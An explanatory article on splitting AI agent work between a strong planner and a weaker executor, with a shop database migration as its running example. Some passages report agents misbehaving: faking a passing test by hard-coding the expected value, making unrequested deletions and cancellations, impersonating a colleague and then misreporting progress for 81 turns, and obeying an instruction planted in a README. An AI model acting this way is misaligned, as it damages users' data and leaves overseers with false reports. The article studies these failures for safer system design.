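# Can weaker executors safely carry out plans drafted by stronger AI systems?

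## What is handed over when one system plans and another acts

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a request, runs a command or a search, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it judges the task finished. Usually one model does all of this, but a planner-executor arrangement splits the work between two parties. The planner, the more capable system, decides the steps and their order. The executor, a less capable model or a person, carries them out. The capability gap is the difference in their skill at the task, and the handover is the point at which the executor takes over.

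Programmers can already use a ready-made version of this arrangement. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a mode named opusplan that uses the company's Opus model for planning and its cheaper Sonnet model for execution, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*.

### Why people divide the work

The plainest reason to have one system plan and another act is cost. Gu and Lin's *Delegent* (2026) attributes the expense of agents to re-reading, because the model goes through its entire context again at every step and each tool call makes that context longer. A cheaper model can do this re-reading for much less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Gu and Lin found a provider that charges $0.039 and $1.25 for Qwen3.8, an open model with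 27 billion parameters, which is roughly 200 times less for input and 32 times less for output.

Trust is another reason to have one system plan and another act. Users may doubt the aims or judgement of the most capable model available and have more confidence in a smaller one. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this situation, where the strong planner has no tools and a small trusted model writes every command. "Trusted" is a term from AI control, the study of how to get safe work out of models that may be working against their users. It means only that people assume the small model tries to follow the user, though it can still make mistakes. Permission limits, which restrict what a model may change, serve the same purpose.

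Separating planning from execution can also keep a person in charge. A person can read a written plan and amend or refuse it before anything has changed, and a person who acts as the executor controls every step. Products vary in how well they support this. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section for users who approve steps as the agent works. But in one Anthropic product, where a stronger model advises a weaker one, Claude Opus 5's advice is encrypted, so the executor can use it but the developer cannot read it. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* directs developers who want to read the advice to the older Opus 4.8.

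An arrangement that serves one of these purposes may fail another. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026) describes a test of the inexpensive models he runs on his own hardware. He planted a harmless instruction in a project's README file, and the agent obeyed it 16 times out of 20. An executor that follows stray text so readily saves money, but its trustworthiness is not a reason to choose it over the planner.

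### A database move in seven steps

Suppose a shop wants to move its customer database to a new server. A strong model inspects the old system and writes this plan for a cheaper model to carry out:

1. Pause scheduled jobs.
2. Back up the database.
3. Copy it to the new server.
4. Convert the date fields and resolve any mismatches.
5. Compare row counts between the old and new databases.
6. Switch the shop over to the new database.
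7. Delete the old database.

This is a fixed plan, a list of steps that the planner settles before execution begins. A conditional plan specifies what to do for each observation the planner foresees the executor might make, but its branches don't help with observations the planner didn't foresee. Step 5 could become conditional: if the counts match, go on to step 6; if the new database has fewer rows, repeat the copy once; if it still has fewer, leave the shop on the old server and report. Planning researchers also call this contingent planning, and *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) applies the term to robots whose planner is a large pretrained model.

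The seven steps look alike on the page, but they require different things of the executor. Mane sorts steps into labour (carrying out something already specified) and judgement (deciding what is correct). He counts a step as judgement if nobody can write its acceptance check before it runs. Step 5 is labour, since two numbers either agree or they don't. Handing over step 4 also hands over a decision, though the step looks routine. "Resolve any mismatches" may mean deciding whether 03/04/2021 is in March or April, and no check written beforehand can settle that. Mane warns of the same problem with the instruction "update the config to match", where the executor had to work out which of two values someone intended. The cheap model picks one with confidence, and later steps rely on it.

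### A plan handed over once, or advice along the way

With opusplan, the stronger model is no longer involved once execution starts. If Sonnet meets the ambiguous dates at step 4, it has only the plan and its own reasoning to resolve them. The advisor tool, an experimental feature of Claude Code, keeps the stronger model available during execution. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* recommends it for long tasks in which most turns are routine but the quality of the plan determines the outcome.

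The weaker model, called the executor, runs the task from start to finish. To get help, it makes an empty call, and Anthropic's server sends the full transcript, including every tool result so far, to a stronger model called the advisor. The advisor has no tools. It returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens, and the executor resumes. If a recommended step fails or the files contradict the advice, the executor is supposed to raise the conflict rather than simply comply.

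Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) presents this as the reverse of the common pattern in which a large model splits up a task and distributes the pieces among small ones. Its results come from models that Anthropic has since replaced. On a multilingual set of programming problems, Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. The comparison is confounded because Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, while Sonnet with the advisor ran with thinking turned off and a suggested system prompt. The gain was much larger for Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Haiku scored 41.2% with an Opus advisor and 19.7% without one. With the advisor, it still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less.

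Those gains depend on the executor calling the advisor at the right moment, and no setting in Claude Code forces it to do so. Anthropic's developers found that a short reminder on the second turn raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7 percentage points, which suggests that Haiku had been calling the advisor too rarely. The same reminder coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points on work where the executor would normally have made its first call at turn seven or later, after it had seen more of the problem. In the shop's case, the advisor helps with step 4 only if the executor recognizes that dates such as 03/04/2021 are ambiguous. Otherwise, the executor will convert them without calling the advisor.

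### Lead models with cheaper helpers

Gu and Lin of the University of Waterloo released Delegent in November 2026. It keeps a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) in charge throughout. The frontier model writes a short brief for one subtask, such as finding the code involved in a bug or running the tests. A small model on local hardware does the subtask in a fresh context and sends back a short report. The frontier model reads only the report, decides whether to accept it, and writes the final patch or answer.

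The frontier model GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, both alone and with Qwen3.8 as its helper. Using the helper cut the cost per task by 67%, from $2.11 to $0.70. On 694 search questions, it answered 663 correctly either way and cost 59% less with help. Delegation slowed the work, raising the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38. The saving also depends on how the lead model works. Claude Opus 5.5, which plans first and does less of the legwork itself, still cost 69% as much with a helper as it did alone.

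A short instruction told the frontier model to delegate investigation and testing and to make the code changes itself, which is why the weak helpers did no damage. Because they had this narrower role, these figures don't prove that a weak model can execute a strong model's plan. On their own, Qwen3.8 solved 5 of 30 DeepSWE tasks and MiniCPM5, a model with 2 billion parameters, solved none. When Gu and Lin removed the instruction, the team with MiniCPM5 solved 22 of 50 tasks, seven fewer than the frontier model alone. In a Delegent-style move of the shop's database, the small model would list the scheduled jobs, survey the date formats and count the rows, and the strong model would convert the dates and delete the old database.

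Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested the riskier division of labor. Their agents had to rebuild 200 programs, each from a working copy whose code they could not see. A strong lead with cheap workers that only explored the program and reported back got 47.5% of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. (Samway and colleagues call these workers planners, though the lead writes the plan that the team follows.) When the cheap workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than the strong model working alone and cost more. The result may depend on how much of the design exists beforehand. On a second benchmark, which supplies the file layout and function stubs, workers were most useful for writing code, but that benchmark has only 16 tasks and current models already score close to the maximum.

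The largest team covered here provides limited evidence about weak executors, because the lead agent and its helpers all ran the same model and so had no capability gap. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how the lead divided the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among 999 helpers, who finished a computer-checked version in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions. The team could also use the proof checker Lean to test every submitted piece, and the shop has no comparable check at step 4.

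### How an executor can be weaker

The most obvious way an executor can be weaker is in skill, which varies by task. Mane found that a 27-billion-parameter model came close to a frontier model at applying a change he had already written down, but was poor at checking its own work. When he set a task that should have ended in a failing test, the agent faked a pass in 10 of 13 configurations by writing the expected value into the code. Skill also limits how long a plan an executor can complete. Researchers measure this as the execution horizon, the number of steps an executor completes without error at a stated success rate.

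An executor may also know less than the planner, even if it is equally capable. In the experiments of Samway and colleagues, each worker received its own subtask but never saw the full task description, so a copy of the planner in that role would have known just as little. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with well-defined inputs and outputs. Delegent's briefs fit that description, unlike the instruction "Resolve any mismatches."

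In Delegent's programming runs, the frontier model could hold up to a million tokens of context, while the small models could hold 131,000. A planner that has read the shop's whole codebase may write steps that rely on more details than the executor can hold in context at once.

Lastly, the executor may get less information about the environment than the planner does. In Wang and colleagues' system, the trusted model writes each command but gets back only the size of the output and an exit code, which signals success or failure. It can compare a step with the user's words but cannot check whether the server or file that the planner names is the one the user meant. The advisor tool reverses this imbalance, since the executor can open any file it has permission to read, while the stronger model has only the transcript.

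### Success and safety

However the work is divided, a run can fail in two ways, which Wang and colleagues score separately. A run is incomplete if it leaves authorised work unfinished, and unauthorised if it changes something the user did not ask to have changed. The same run can be both. Safe completion means finishing all the authorised work and making no unauthorised changes.

An executor that stops before step 1 of the shop's plan does no harm, but it also moves no data. Another might complete all seven steps and, while converting the dates, merge customer records that look like duplicates. The shop would then have a working database but would have lost data that was not part of the job.

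Wang and colleagues gave 96 requests to a small model and a strong one, each working alone. The requests were to cancel jobs, restart services or clear out storage, and many were ambiguous. The small model took an unauthorised action in 1 run and left 92 incomplete. The strong model took unauthorised actions in 15 runs and left 77 incomplete. The small model was far safer by the count of unauthorised actions, but it safely completed only 4 requests, compared with 9 for the strong one. A run that ends with a sensible question to the user can count as incomplete, so the scoring can penalise caution.

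Other researchers have tried to give proper credit for stopping. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, labels safe runs that miss a feasible goal separately from harmless stops where no safe way to finish existed. If a weak executor harmlessly gives up on a feasible task that a better one could have finished, its run counts as safe but not completed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measures how long coding agents continue after they have enough evidence that something blocks the task, and records unsafe requests and working patches as separate results. The lunar robotics paper also separates safety from completion, proving them in different theorems. The completion theorem requires a planner that finds a valid plan of up to a set length whenever one exists.

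High success rates can hide the second kind of failure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one. The 12.8% includes runs on deliberately ambiguous requests, which all counted as successes because the test set no goal that an agent could miss. On the 156 clear requests, the share was 4.1%. The difference between models is more telling. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

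These were single agents that planned and acted for themselves. A handover adds the risk that the user's limits get lost. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies harmless programming tasks in which agents complete the task but also take actions nobody requested, such as deleting an old settings file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. The shop's seven steps contain no such statement. If the owner told the planner to leave the order history alone and the planner passed on only the steps, the executor can't know about that limit.

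## How errors travel from the plan to the result

Suppose the shop finishes its move and finds wrong dates in the new database. The planner may have told the executor to read every date as day first, although some records put the month first, and the executor followed that instruction. A more reliable executor wouldn't fix this, because it would still apply the wrong rule. The same damage could also occur if the planner gave the right rule for each record and the executor misapplied it. This calls for a different remedy, since a better planner can't help much if the executor slips on one record in a hundred.

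*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a mathematical study of how models carry out multi-step tasks, separates the planner's errors from the executor's. If the planner writes a wrong plan at most 5% of the time, and the executor fails on a right plan at most 10% of the time, then at most 15% of runs fail. This sum counts every wrong plan as a failed run, though in practice executors sometimes reach the right result despite a wrong plan.

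### When the plan is wrong

In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) gave a weak model 1,319 school arithmetic problems, with and without plans from a stronger one. The executor was LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model fills in words throughout a blank answer in repeated passes, instead of writing from left to right. The planner, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote about 100 tokens per problem without seeing the answers. St Sauver then altered the plans in several ways.

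| What the executor received with the problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The planner's real plan | 87.2% |
| The real plan with its words shuffled | 80.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.2% |
| No plan | 75.6% |
| The right strategy with wrong numbers | 74.5% |
| A plan for a different problem | 71.0% |
| A plausible but wrong strategy | 59.3% |

A plan for a different problem lowered the executor's score by 4.6 percentage points, while a wrong strategy for the right problem lowered it by 16.3. The executor could evidently ignore much of an irrelevant plan. It had more trouble with a relevant but mistaken one, which is the kind of error a capable planner is likely to make.

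Wrong numbers in the plan did almost no harm, because the executor was also given the problem and worked out the numbers itself. This protection depends on what the planner passes on. The workers in Samway and colleagues' study received only their own subtasks, so they had much less to check their instructions against.

With the real plans, the executor still got 169 problems wrong, and St Sauver sorted these by hand. In 100 of them, the plan was right and the executor made an arithmetic mistake. In 27, the error came from the plan. In the other 42, the answer was badly formatted or missing. St Sauver found no failure in which the executor had ignored the plan. With this strong planner and weak executor, execution errors outnumbered planning errors by nearly four to one.

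A good plan can also make the executor fail problems it would have solved alone. With the real plans, LLaDA solved 71.4% of the problems it had failed unaided, but failed 7.7% of those it had solved. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three numbers to reach a target, it failed 55% of the problems it had solved unaided, even though its overall score rose from 19.1% to 31.2%. Someone who adds a planner to a working system should therefore expect some new failures, even if there are fewer failures overall.

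Plans from weaker planners lowered LLaDA's score on the arithmetic problems below its score with no plan. LLaDA solved 74.0% with plans from Llama 3.1, a model of its own size, and 68.8% with plans from a 3-billion-parameter Llama. St Sauver also found that in the early passes, LLaDA's internal attention gave every kind of plan more than its share of weight, including the wrong strategies and the random tokens, so LLaDA showed no sign of discounting bad plans. Plans may influence a conventional executor less, since the same real plans raised the score of a conventional Llama model of the same size by 5.7 points, about half of LLaDA's gain.

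### Weak planners and weak executors

A developer who can afford only one strong model must choose whether to use it for planning or execution. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared pairings of planner and executor models on 84 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel booking and office software. The planner could read accounts and calendars but not change them, and it wrote subtasks for the executor, which had the tools. After each round, the planner could look at the results and revise the plan. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

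| Stronger and weaker model | Strong model in both roles | Strong planner, weak executor | Weak planner, strong executor | Weak model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 70.2 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 76.2 |

Among the GPT models, using the weaker model as the planner lowered performance by more than 21 points, while using it only as the executor made no measurable difference. In the Gemini family, a weak planner also did more damage than a weak executor, but the weak executor alone lowered performance by almost 24 points, so a good plan was far from enough. The DeepSeek pairs show no such pattern, probably because the two models do about equally well on these tasks.

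The 48.7 figure is odd because GPT-5-nano did worse as a planner when it had the better executor. The better executor may have carried out bad subtasks more completely, but Dong and colleagues don't test that explanation.

These planners stayed involved throughout, so a weak one could make mistakes at several points and a strong one had several chances to recover. In a separate test with more rounds, GPT-5 planning for GPT-5-mini completed 69.5% of tasks when neither model could see the earlier steps and 86.6% when only the planner could. Letting the executor see them too did not raise the rate further. A planner that hands over once, as in opusplan, cannot use a record of earlier steps. Dong and colleagues also found that manipulating the planner generally did more harm than manipulating the executor.

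### How long a bad start stays hidden

Planning errors are harmful partly because so much work comes after them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down on long tasks, gives the example of a plan that deletes the backups too early. Each later step may look sensible, but that one error can invalidate all of them and leave the agent unable to recover.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

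In one run from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. No later step could have succeeded, however well the agent carried it out, and the change of name was also unauthorised.

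Wang, Wen and colleagues judge that going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. These judgements come from an AI model, Claude, which read each run in full. Human labels of the decisive mistake already existed for 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those Claude placed the origin earlier than people had. Because every run in the sample failed, the study can't measure how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

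Planners get less accurate as they plan further ahead. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for their next three actions instead of only the next one, and correctness fell for every model, even though the models could see the results of their earlier actions. This is a reason to hand over a long task in short stretches, if the planner can look at the results in between.

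### How small errors add up

Now suppose the plan is right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive how far an executor will get from its accuracy on a single step. Call that accuracy p. Assume that p is the same at every step, that a result at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and that the executor never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting H steps right is p^H. To find the length at which the executor still succeeds with probability s, set

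p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and dividing by ln(p) gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, H is the execution horizon.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 37% |
| 99.8% | 346 | 53 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 99% |

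At high accuracy, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Raising accuracy by half a percentage point adds less than one step to the horizon of an executor at 90%, but 69 steps for one at 99%.

Single-step tests make the capability gap easy to underestimate, because a planner that gets 99.9% of steps right looks almost the same as an executor that gets 99% right. But the planner's horizon, the length of plan it could finish half the time, is 693 steps. The executor has about one chance in a thousand of completing a plan that long without a mistake.

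The shop's plan has seven steps, but if the executor needs 100 commands to carry them out and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error in 37% of attempts. The 50% threshold is a convention for comparing models, and that success rate is too low for work on a customer database. To finish without an error 90% of the time, the same executor could run only about ten commands.

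### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how real models behave over many steps, using a task that needs no planning. A dictionary pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan, and the model always has access to the dictionary, which contains all the information the task requires.

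In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the smallest were almost perfect on the first word, but even for the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, a constant step accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to give that result, so the model must have become less accurate after its nearly perfect start. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first step was similar.

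The models stayed close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They had trouble keeping the total up to date when they had to do both.

Some of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To test whether the models' own mistakes also contributed, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model added the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier mistakes rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

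Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, got worse as the record filled with errors. This doesn't change the execution horizon, since an unbroken run ends at the first mistake, but it does affect how much damage an executor does if it carries on afterwards.

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after an error-free one. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the software deleted the reasoning from previous turns, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Merely prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

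Thinking also let models do many more steps in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps. However, adding up a list is unusually simple, and a model could in principle learn to do it in parallel rather than step by step.

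When an executor doesn't reason before acting, limiting how much of its own history it sees can reduce errors. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzle-like tasks, likewise finds that splitting the work into isolated steps makes execution more reliable, and that isolating the steps matters more than shortening the context. Gu and Lin's Delegent similarly starts each subtask in a fresh context. However, an executor with no memory of step 5 starts step 6 without the result of that step's row-count check.

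Self-conditioning may also occur in tasks more realistic than sums. Sinha and colleagues read through labelled failures from three such tests and estimated that 48% of failures on household tasks, 33% on shopping tasks and 20% on general-assistant questions looked like self-conditioning. They call these potential cases because it is hard to tell which steps were correct in such tasks.

### Long chains that models get right

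A newer benchmark seems to show that length does little harm. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models chains of rules such as "if X then Y, if Y then Z", using meaningless names, and asked whether the last item followed from the first. At 128 links, 14 of the 16 models scored 95% or more, and the worst scored 70%. By comparison, an executor that got each step right 99% of the time and couldn't correct itself would complete 128 links without an error only 28% of the time.

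Unlike in the running total task, the model receives all the rules at once and gives a single answer, so it never has to build on its own earlier mistakes. More importantly, the correct answer in this part of the benchmark was always "True". A model could score 100% by answering "True" whenever the rules looked like an unbroken chain, without following any of the links.

Other results from the same benchmark suggest that some models did just that. When Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a link in the middle of a five-link chain, the right answer became "Indeterminate". Six of the seven models without special training in reasoning never gave it, and the seventh gave it in 0.3% of trials. They usually answered "True". The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The prompt didn't specify that "Indeterminate" was the right answer if the rules conflicted, so some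 models may have misunderstood the options. The test also had only 20 trials for each chain length and included no frontier models.

So the benchmark is weak evidence that models can carry out 128 dependent actions. It does support the narrower claim that models can handle a long input when they don't have to keep track of a changing total or database, which fits with the lookup test of Sinha and colleagues. For someone handing over a plan, the contradictions are more worrying than the length, because an executor that follows a tidy sequence despite a plain conflict will also follow a wrong plan despite the evidence against it.

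### Newer horizons

The running-total results come from 2025 models. More recent figures exist, but they measure different things.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event causes the next. Two of the strongest models of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (run inside Claude Code), scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. Without Claude Code, Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps. GPT-6 Astra held up best inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. The same model can thus have quite different horizons depending on the software around it, so a figure for a bare model may be a poor guide to how it will perform as an executor. The scores measure how well the simulated world works rather than the share of flawless runs, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

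The best-known horizon figures come from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and are given in human working time instead of steps. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a human expert an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra says the interval is wide because there were too few very long tasks and the best models could already do almost all of the test. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

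Time horizons measured in hours don't convert into numbers of steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon also covers planning and execution together, so an executor given a good plan might get further than its time horizon suggests. It might also fail on steps that a more capable planner found easy.

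### What checking buys

Checking can lengthen the horizon without a better executor. Suppose an executor makes an error on 1% of steps, and a check catches 80% of those errors in time for the executor to repair them. Errors then remain on only 0.2% of steps, which raises the executor's 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 346.

The calculation needs the same assumptions as the formula, except that the executor can now correct some mistakes. It also needs several more:

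- The check catches 80% of errors at every step, including the hard ones.
- The executor repairs every error that the check catches, before a later step relies on it.
- The check never leads the executor to spoil a step that was right.
- It is possible to undo the error. (Irreversible steps have a section of their own below.)

Step 5 of the shop's plan, which compares row counts, shows how the assumption about coverage can fail. It would catch nearly every missing record but no wrong dates, so it would not make step 4 safer even if missing records made up 80% of all errors. Also, if a check's standard comes from the plan, work that correctly follows a wrong plan will pass.

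Repairs can also fail. In *Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the executor follows the planner's steps strictly and in order, and each step includes the result the planner expects. If the run fails, the executor picks out the part of the plan that needs changing and the planner rewrites only that part. On travel and scheduling problems, without special training, a diffusion planner's repairs succeeded 53.7% of the time and a conventional planner's 27.0%. After training on household and crafting tasks, the two did about equally well. These were repairs to whole plans, but if only 53.7% of the single-step errors caught by the check in the example were repaired, the horizon would be about 121 steps instead of 346.

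In their interactive tests, Kumar and colleagues ran each repaired plan from the original state. The shop can do that while it still has the old database and a backup, but not once the executor has emailed customers the wrong delivery dates.

Checking also introduces errors. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their previous total before each new addition. The Gemma models improved at first, but the rechecking used up their context sooner. The Qwen models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. If a check in the example above spoiled one correct step in 500, the horizon would fall from 346 steps to about 174. Counting rows with a short program avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer such checks where the task allows them.

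### Leaving the planner's path

The horizon formula treats a run with one mistake the same as a run with fifty, because neither is flawless. But safety also depends on how much damage the mistakes do. A result from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, describes how that damage can grow.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) considers a follower that copies an expert on a task of T steps, where each bad step carries a penalty of at most 1. The follower has an error rate of at most ε in the situations that the expert would encounter. After a mistake, though, it may be in a situation that the expert never showed it, and it may not act sensibly there. In the worst case, it then does badly at every remaining step.

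The chance that the follower first leaves the expert's path at any given step is at most ε. If it does so at the start, it can lose up to T. If it does so one step later, it can lose up to T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which is never more than ε × T². Ross and Bagnell state the bound in this simpler form: the follower's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

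With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound on the loss is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the bound. If the follower could return to the planned path immediately after each mistake, the expected loss would be 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200.

A fixed plan contains steps only for the situations the planner expected. If an executor misses a table while copying a shop's database and then follows the rest of the plan, it will still convert the dates, switch the shop to the new database and delete the original. A conditional step that repeats the copy when the row counts disagree can correct the error. A stronger model that remains available for advice can also help, provided that the executor notices the problem and asks.

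The bound gives the worst case, and an executor may do much better because a language model has skills beyond what it learned from watching the planner. The self-conditioning results are a reason not to rely too heavily on those skills, since models that don't think first got worse when their own record contained mistakes.

### Do agents follow the plans they declare?

In the cases so far, the executor followed the plan or made a mistake in trying to, but it can also do something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write and carry out plans for household tasks in a text-based simulation, two sets of web tasks and a set of software repairs. The plan stayed in the model's context while the model chose one action at a time, as in the usual agent loop. An automatic checker counted a plan as followed if the agent carried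 out all the plan's checkable steps in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

On the household tasks, the models kept to their plans in 22% to 27% of runs. They did so in 12% to 25% of runs on software repairs, 28% to 45% on one set of web tasks, and 42% to 68% on the other. The models kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

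The very different settings may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of St Sauver, who found no failure caused by ignoring the plan. LLaDA wrote one answer to an arithmetic problem and received no new information while writing it. The agents in this study received a new result after every action, which could distract them from the plan or give them a good reason to leave it.

The percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 household runs, the checker agreed only weakly with two human readers, scoring 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The readers agreed with each other about as weakly, at 0.35, so even people find it hard to judge whether an agent has kept to a plan. Each model also carried out its own plan, so there was no capability gap between planner and executor. A weaker executor might stray more often because it misunderstands the steps, or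 less often because it generates fewer alternatives.

Leaving the plan did not always lead to failure. DeepSeek-V4 kept to its plan in 27% of the household runs but completed the task in 48%, so at least 21% of its runs succeeded without following the declared plan. People who judge an executor only by its results would miss these departures. The departures matter if someone approved the plan on the understanding that the executor would carry out only those steps.

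Oota and colleagues then built executors whose software enforces the structure of the plan. The best of these raised DeepSeek-V4's success on household tasks from 48% to 92%, and on software repairs from 36% to 44%. Obedience to the plan seems to explain only a small part of these gains. The executor that reached 92% tried several plans and chose the best attempt, and the one that reached 44% split the task among workers under a coordinator. When the software held DeepSeek-V4 to a single fixed plan with no revisions, it completed 56% of the household tasks and 37% of the software repairs, only a little better than when the plan was only advice. On the web tasks where agents had followed their plans most faithfully, enforcing a fixed plan lowered DeepSeek-V4's success from 47% to 37%.

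## What a plan assumes without saying

An executor can carry out every step of a plan correctly and still do damage, because the plan may depend on something that nobody wrote down. Step 1 of the shop's plan pauses the scheduled jobs, and the later steps assume they stay paused. Suppose the old server reboots after the copy in step 3 and the jobs start again. One of them writes new customer addresses to the old database. The row counts in step 5 still match, because changing an address doesn't add a row. The executor converts the dates, switches the shop over and, at step 7, deletes the old database along with the new addresses.

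The plan requires the jobs to stay off until the move is over, but step 1 only instructs the executor to pause them. This is a hidden dependency, a condition that a plan requires but does not state.

### Preconditions, causal links and threats

In classical planning, the branch of AI in which programs work out plans by logic, each action has preconditions and effects. Preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action can work, and effects are the facts the action makes true or false. A plan is valid if each step's preconditions hold when that step begins and the goal holds at the end.

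A causal link records an earlier step, the fact it makes true, and the later step that has that fact as a precondition. In the shop's plan, one link runs from step 3, which copies the old database into the new one, to step 7, which deletes the old one. Copying ensures that the new database holds everything in the old one, and the deletion is safe only while that stays true.

A threat is an action that could come between the two ends of a link and make the fact false. The restarted job is a threat to the link between steps 3 and 7. When a planning program finds a threat among the plan's own steps, it moves that step before the link begins or after it ends. It can't move a reboot, because the reboot isn't one of the plan's steps. Classical planners usually assume that nothing changes the world except the plan's own actions.

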